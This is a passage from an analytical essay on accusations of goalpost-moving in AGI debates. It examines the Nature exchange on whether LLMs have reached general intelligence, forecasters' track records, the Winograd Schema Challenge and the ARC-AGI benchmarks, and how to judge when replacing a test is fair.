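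OpenAI's charter sets a stricter test, and nobody at the launch showed that Astra passed it. The company mainly presented benchmark scores. ARC Prize, which runs one of those benchmarks, called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told the Australian Computer Society that this benchmark covers only one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

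### Whether critics raised the bar

Altman has made the opposite accusation. The Decoder reported him saying that "a lot of people" would have accepted GPT-4 or GPT-5 as AGI ten years earlier, and that they now see "a nice little chatbot". He didn't name anyone, so nobody can check what those people used to think.

Mark Gubrud, the physicist who coined the term AGI in 1997, agreed in March 2026 that it had been achieved, according to Foxxe Labs' *NVIDIA CEO Claims AGI Achievement While New Benchmark Shows AI Still Struggles*. His reason was that models command language and general knowledge at "roughly high-human level" and work thousands of times faster. This is a looser standard than his original definition, which also required systems to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The models of March 2026 were nowhere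 near meeting that requirement.

The fullest argument that AGI is here appeared in Nature in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. According to a summary by Johnson, who is from their university, they say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mind or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or knows everything, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine.

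They sort the evidence into three levels:

| Level | Examples | Do LLMs reach it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative work | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few humans manage it |

According to the comment reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, people credit one another with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

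This is a good answer to anyone who says a system can't be general until it deserves a Nobel prize, though it is less clear that many critics say so. Even Marcus's bet with Brundage doesn't require a Nobel-worthy discovery for AGI.

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, accuses Marcus of raising the bar. It says he helped develop a definition of AGI "but then shifted the debate" to the ten harder tasks in his bet. But he made the bet in December 2024, before the definition came out in October 2025. The definition he endorsed is an easier test because its standard is a well-educated adult. He may have talked more about the bet since then, but he didn't invent it to avoid being held to the definition.

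The argument in Nature is weak where it moves from test results to generality. A person who wins an olympiad medal can nearly always do many other things, such as learn an unfamiliar job in a few months, so the medal is evidence of much more than mathematical ability. It is weaker evidence of such breadth in a machine, which may be brilliant at olympiad problems and poor at something every medallist finds easy. Chen and colleagues reply, correctly, that no single test is decisive and that the evidence accumulates, but they need to show that it accumulates across "almost all" cognitive tasks.

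Their definition also seems to narrow during the argument. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that they begin with the tasks humans can do and later dismiss as anthropocentric the ones that involve controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, similarly complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the terms were interchangeable.

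### The replies in Nature

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature with *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on Marcus's newsletter. In the longer version, they accuse others of "weakening the term". They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that nobody has met that standard.

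They cite a well-known 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who gave a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more. A chess program does well in a few environments and badly in the rest, so its score is low.

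The formula captures what the three authors mean by generality, but Legg and Hutter didn't say how high an agent must score to count as generally intelligent, so they set no threshold that anyone could later lower. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. The replies would be stronger if they relied on Gubrud's definition, which is older and more demanding. But that definition is largely about practical work, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues list economic definitions among the ones that changed the subject.

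They also describe their opponents' evidence a little unfairly. They say Chen and colleagues treat passing the Turing test as evidence of AGI, and point out that people have gamed the test with simple chatbots. But the Turing test is only the lowest of the three levels.

Their best evidence is an experiment on judging news sources. Language models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. So a model can match people's answers on a test and still differ from them in a way that matters to anyone relying on it.

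Some of their other evidence quickly became outdated. They played down AI's solutions to several of Erdős's problems as rapid recombination of known techniques. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is much harder to dismiss as an obscure problem that few people had tried. Their main concern was whether models are reliable at ordinary work, and the proof doesn't show that they are.

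Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, that we have no alternative explanation when a person behaves intelligently, whereas we already know that an LLM works by statistically predicting the next token. He says that to establish AGI, one would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

No computer program could pass that test, because everything a program does has a mechanism behind it. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, Vannacci would also need a reason to keep calling people intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the authors he was answering, says that researchers still don't understand why they succeeded.

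The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the argument on Daily Nous. An enormous look-up table could in principle give a sensible answer to every question, but nobody would call it intelligent. So whether good behaviour is evidence of intelligence depends on what else we know about its source. He accepts such behaviour as evidence in people because we know they have human brains and aren't cheating.

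Maudlin and Vannacci are not moving the goalposts, because they deny that behaviour alone can settle the question, a position they can hold however well the models perform. Marcus can't use this defence, because he has cited models' silly answers as evidence since 2020.

### How the optimists' forecasts turned out

Optimists who gave dates have a mixed record:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Result |
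|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Wrong about needing fewer of them, partly right about images |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2021 | A year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 | Held up well |
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong for the industry |
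| Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | April 2025 | AGI within three to five years | Open until 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | By August 2025 | "Powerful AI" could arrive by 2027 | Open, but "could" makes it hard to fail |

Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, wrote his scenario more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He and his co-authors have since credited it with anticipating models that reason step by step, US controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. Williams, who is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, also thinks the scenario held up "surprisingly well", which means more because forecasters tend to remember their own hits. The scenario also got some things wrong. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about that level in 2022.

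A detailed story has one advantage over Marcus's lists because most of its details could easily have been wrong. But Kokotajlo put no probabilities on them, so nobody can give him a Brier score. He is also famous partly because this scenario did well. Other people wrote scenarios in 2021 that nobody now checks, so his one good result is weaker evidence about optimists in general than about him.

Amodei's forecast about code was shorter and much easier to check. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. By September, AI was not writing 90% of the code across the software industry. In October he said the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with.

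That may have been so, and Anthropic was a sensible place to look for an early sign. But he had said "the code" without qualification, and he limited the claim to his own company and its partners only after the deadline had passed. If a critic had defended a failed prediction that way, optimists would have accused him of moving the goalposts.

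## Critics' tests that were passed and replaced, and when replacement is fair

Amodei narrowed his forecast about code after the deadline had passed. Critics face a similar temptation when a machine passes a test they designed. Davis, for example, had helped Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, develop the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. They expected it to require common sense. By the end of 2019, language models were getting about 90% of the questions right. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that the machines had common sense.

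### Trophies and suitcases

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued that a program could do better than guessing what a pronoun refers to only by working out what was going on. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. People hardly notice that they have made a choice, but a program would have to know that things fail to fit when they are too big or the container is too small. In another pair, from Terry Winograd's 1972 work, town councillors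 refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Grammar doesn't reveal who "they" are, so the reader has to know something about councillors and demonstrators.

A program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a simple rule such as "pick the first noun" is right only half the time. The designers also rejected pairs that could be solved by word association. In one rejected pair, women stopped taking pills because they were either "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", and a reader can tell whether "they" means the women or the pills without reading the rest of the sentence. Levesque and his co-authors wanted the test to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text would not help much.

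Machines did poorly on the Winograd Schema Challenge at first. Six systems entered its only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a set of pronoun questions similar to the originals. The first system to beat chance on the original questions scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people.

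Some researchers had expected this. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and do nothing to solve the problem of understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it.

### What success was supposed to show

In 2012 Levesque and colleagues considered two claims about a program that passed their test. The stronger was that it would almost certainly be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred the weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way that, in people, we would say shows thinking. The weaker claim was arguably true of the models of 2019.

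The designers also believed that a program would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it". But a few paragraphs later they wrote that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. So they had promised to accept a statistical winner and then given themselves a reason to reject one. They also didn't explain how to tell whether a program trained on text had picked up knowledge of the world.

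When models started passing the test, Davis and Morgenstern, to their credit, mostly blamed the test instead of using this escape clause. With Kocijan, Marcus and Thomas Lukasiewicz, they wrote that the challenge had relied on two assumptions that "turned out to be false": that a system which passed would have common sense, and that it could act intelligently. The test was easy for people and easy to mark, but it did not adequately measure common sense.

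They denied that the test had ever supported the conclusion. They admitted that machines had met the condition and that the designers had been wrong about what this would mean, so they didn't move the goalposts.

Kocijan and colleagues based their judgment of the models partly on work by Elazar and others, who found that scores fell significantly after they corrected for generous marking, giveaways in the questions and help from the training data. Some of these flaws can't explain much of the models' high scores on their own. For example, word associations give away the answers to 37 of the 273 standard questions. A model that scored 90.1% got 246 questions right. Even if those included all 37 giveaways, it answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, which is still 89%.

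Marking each sentence separately is also lenient, because a program that gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair will always get one right. But a model that gets 90% of the sentences right must get both right in at least 80% of the pairs. Memory of the published questions can't fully explain the high scores either, since one system scored 89.0% in June 2019 on questions the designers had never released.

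Researchers trained some of these systems on many similar pronoun questions (one collection has about 44,000). The critics' best argument is that a model can become good at those questions without being able to use the same knowledge elsewhere. It might correctly apply the fact that small objects fit into large containers when choosing what "it" refers to, but not when planning how to pack a van.

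To check whether a model that passes a test has the knowledge the test was meant to measure, researchers can give it other tasks that need the same knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues cited Marcus and Davis's article about GPT-3, which proposed sawing a door in half to get a table through it. GPT-4 later answered those prompts correctly, so anyone who applies the article's verdict to newer models needs newer evidence.

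### Whether the old failures still count

Failing the Winograd test is evidence that a machine lacks common sense, even if passing doesn't prove that it has it, because nearly everyone can solve Winograd schemas. Most intelligent people play chess badly, so failing at chess is little evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

Suppose that a program with common sense would pass 95% of the time. In 2011 a program without it might have had a 1% chance of passing, and by 2019, with better methods, an 80% chance. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

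| | With common sense | Without it, 2011 | Without it, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 95% | 1% | 80% |
| Chance of failing | 5% | 99% | 20% |

In 2011, a pass would have been 95 times as likely from a program with common sense as from one without, so it would have been excellent evidence of common sense. By 2019 it was only about 1.2 times as likely, so it was very weak evidence. A failure was about 20 times as likely from a program without common sense as from one with it in 2011, and still four times as likely in 2019.

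So a critic can treat the failures of 2016 as evidence and discount the successes of 2019 without being inconsistent. But the critic can't just assume the 80%, and needs an independent reason to think that a program without common sense could pass, such as silly answers to other questions that need the same knowledge.

Researchers have since built several successors to the test, including the one with 44,000 questions, and models reached near-human scores on that too. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any test of many small questions of one type can measure common sense, because somebody can always train a model on similar questions. They suggest longer tasks, such as reading a whole document and giving free-form answers to questions about it. Marcus's tasks about films and novels are of this kind. Such tasks are harder to cheat on but harder to mark, so critics who adopt them will argue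 more about who won.

### ARC-AGI and its successors

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, routinely replaces the tests in ARC-AGI, the puzzle series he started in 2019. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and that standard, so the tests have to advance as AI does.

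| Version | Task | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 75.7% and 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | 10% for GPT-5 in August 2025 | 91% for the best competition entry in December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 0.5% in March 2026, 7.8% in July | 81% with the standard software and 100% with software that keeps the model's reasoning between moves, both by December 2026 |
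| ARC-AGI-4 (planned for early 2027) | Come up with new ideas | – | – |

The scores for the first version come from Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024). The early scores for the third version come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the December results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

OpenAI's o3 received two scores on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, using 172 times as much computing for the higher one. Chollet called the result surprising and important. But in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he wrote that passing the test was not the same as achieving AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He added that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

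Chollet's rule answers most of the charge that he moved the goalposts with ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, because he had already said what would convince him, and a high score on one version did not meet that standard. The rule is a weaker defense for ARC-AGI-1. The post that states it also reports o3's scores, so the post can't show that he had settled on the rule before a model scored well on the first version.

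The rule also has a serious weakness because nobody can show that a system has met it. If people fail to find a suitable task, there may be none left, or they may not have looked hard enough. Marcus's offer to find errors in GPT-4 within a day had a similar problem, although Chollet at least requires that ordinary people find the task easy. A usable version of Chollet's rule would specify how long people have to design the tasks, what share of untrained adults must solve them and how badly the AI must do.

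We can still measure how long each version of ARC lasts. The first lasted five years and the second less than two. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third after about six months, although no model has scored above 81% using the standard software. This pattern could mean that easy tasks that defeat AI are running out, or only that developers have become better at preparing for ARC's kind of puzzle. The evidence that such tasks are running out would be stronger if models were passing other people's new tests just as quickly.

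Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will target an "invention gap", with tasks that call for new ideas. Chollet will have kept to the rule if regular people find those tasks easy, but ARC Prize will have raised the pass mark if only unusually inventive people can do them.

### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

The best reason to replace a test is poor construct validity. A test is a poor measure of an ability if a system can pass without having it, or if the questions cover only a small part of it. The Winograd collection had both faults. As an example of the second, only one of its schemas involved reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, and very few involved practical crafts such as knitting.

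Data contamination is another good reason to replace a test. Levesque and his co-authors called their test Google-proof because they assumed nobody had put the answers online, but they published more than a hundred schemas with answers. A critic who then asks for new questions of the same kind and difficulty isn't changing what counts as success.

Critics usually question a test's validity when a machine passes, but a machine can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the software that connected the model to the games. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

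Zeng and colleagues went further without changing the model. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. The model scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% on the official software. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of their method, because they reran games with poor results at a higher setting and kept the better score. But the reruns can hardly account for most of such a large difference.

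ARC Prize sensibly uses standard software so that it can compare different companies' models on equal terms. The low score was therefore a fair result for that set-up, but it was poor evidence that the model couldn't explore or plan. Critics who discount a model's success because it used a shortcut should also discount a failure caused by the test's set-up.

### Patel's case for moving the goalposts

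Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton and Sutskever, defended some shifting of the goalposts in December 2025, though he agreed that the accusation of shifting them is often fair. He said that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work, and it clearly had not. Researchers had overcome what he once considered the main obstacles, such as general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning, but most office jobs still needed people. He concluded that there was more to intelligence and work than he had realised, and that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow.

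Patel openly says he changed his mind, so this isn't moving the goalposts in the strict sense. His argument is also reasonable. When a system passes a test but the expected result doesn't follow, it makes sense to suspect that something else is needed too.

However, companies may have been slow to use models that were already good enough, a possibility that also complicates deBoer's bet about the economy. Patel mostly blames the models, which he says can't learn on the job as a new employee does. He also forecast that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on this kind of learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but that AI still won't have automated all knowledge work. If models learn on the job by then and do automate all such work, he will have been wrong to think that something else was missing.

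### Standards that people fail too

In *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective in 2022, the neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel accused critics of retreating into arguments about terminology. When models start to match people's abilities, he wrote, critics change the meaning of "intelligent" so that a machine must also reason as people do. He called the human mind "an impossible goalpost", because neuroscientists don't understand how it works well enough for anyone to build a machine on the same principles.

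Hoel's main example was Marcus, who had asked whether GPT-3 was a good model of the human mind. But Marcus is a psychologist and had been asking that about neural networks since at least 2001, long before they could write an essay, so he didn't invent the requirement to avoid giving GPT-3 credit. Hoel's complaint is fairer when a critic uses the question to dismiss what a system can do, since a machine can be very capable without working like a human mind. Williams similarly says that responsible sceptics shouldn't assume human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could reproduce.

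Hoel also overstated how wrong Marcus's predictions were. In 2012 Marcus had written in The New Yorker that deep learning techniques lacked ways of representing causal relationships and had no obvious way of performing logical inferences. He added that they were "likely to face challenges" in acquiring abstract ideas such as "sibling". Hoel wrote that all these predictions had proved wrong. But Marcus, like Dreyfus in 1965, was mostly describing the systems of the day. Only the remark about abstract ideas is a prediction, and later success doesn't refute it, because researchers can face challenges and then overcome them.

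Hoel is more convincing on what counts as human performance. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, compares models with human raters who could search the internet and worked half an hour to two hours a day over several weeks. The models answered almost immediately and, as far as Hoel knew, without looking anything up.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of our own. For instance, critics complain that neural networks need an enormous number of training images, although a child who turns a toy over for a minute also sees it from a great many angles. They also complain that networks can't explain their decisions, though people often make up reasons for their own.

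Buckner's point is relevant to a common proposal to repair the Winograd test by making the program explain its answer. People resolve most pronouns without noticing, so they may not know how they did it either.

People also make mistakes. Davis once read that the novelist Jim Powell had found letters written by the 19th-century novelist George Meredith "to his great-great-grandmother". He thought this meant Meredith's great-great-grandmother, though she would almost certainly have died before Meredith could write to her. He didn't realise she was Powell's until later in the article. Nobody would infer from this that Davis lacks common sense.

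A critic can reply that the rate of errors matters, and that people make far fewer mistakes like this than GPT-3 did. That is a good reply if people and machines have answered the same questions under similar conditions. ARC Prize's comparisons meet this condition better than most. For ARC-AGI-3, it counted how many actions people needed the first time they saw each game, and found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that figure describes people as a group and doesn't measure how an ordinary person would score.

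### Revisions that predict something

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a useful way to separate good revisions of a theory from bad ones. He noted that scientists seldom abandon a theory the first time it fails, and that they are often right to keep it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet should be and found Neptune. Lakatos called a revision progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only rescues the theory from the failure.

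Chollet conceded that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had managed before, but maintained that it was not AGI. If he had stopped there, he would only have been protecting his view, since no score could have counted against it. But he also predicted that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30%, even with a lot of computing, while a smart person could still score over 95% without training. Eight months later, GPT-5, a newer model, scored 10% on it. The revision was progressive by Lakatos's standard because it made a new prediction that held up, at least for machines.

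He deserves somewhat less credit than the astronomers, though. He had some early results when he made the prediction. A test's designers can also keep making it harder until current systems fail, whereas the astronomers had no control over Neptune's position. He also didn't predict how long the gap would last, and within two years the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had passed 90%. ARC Prize could take a bigger risk with ARC-AGI-4 by naming, before the launch, the ability it thinks today's systems lack and a score it expects none of them to reach by a particular date.
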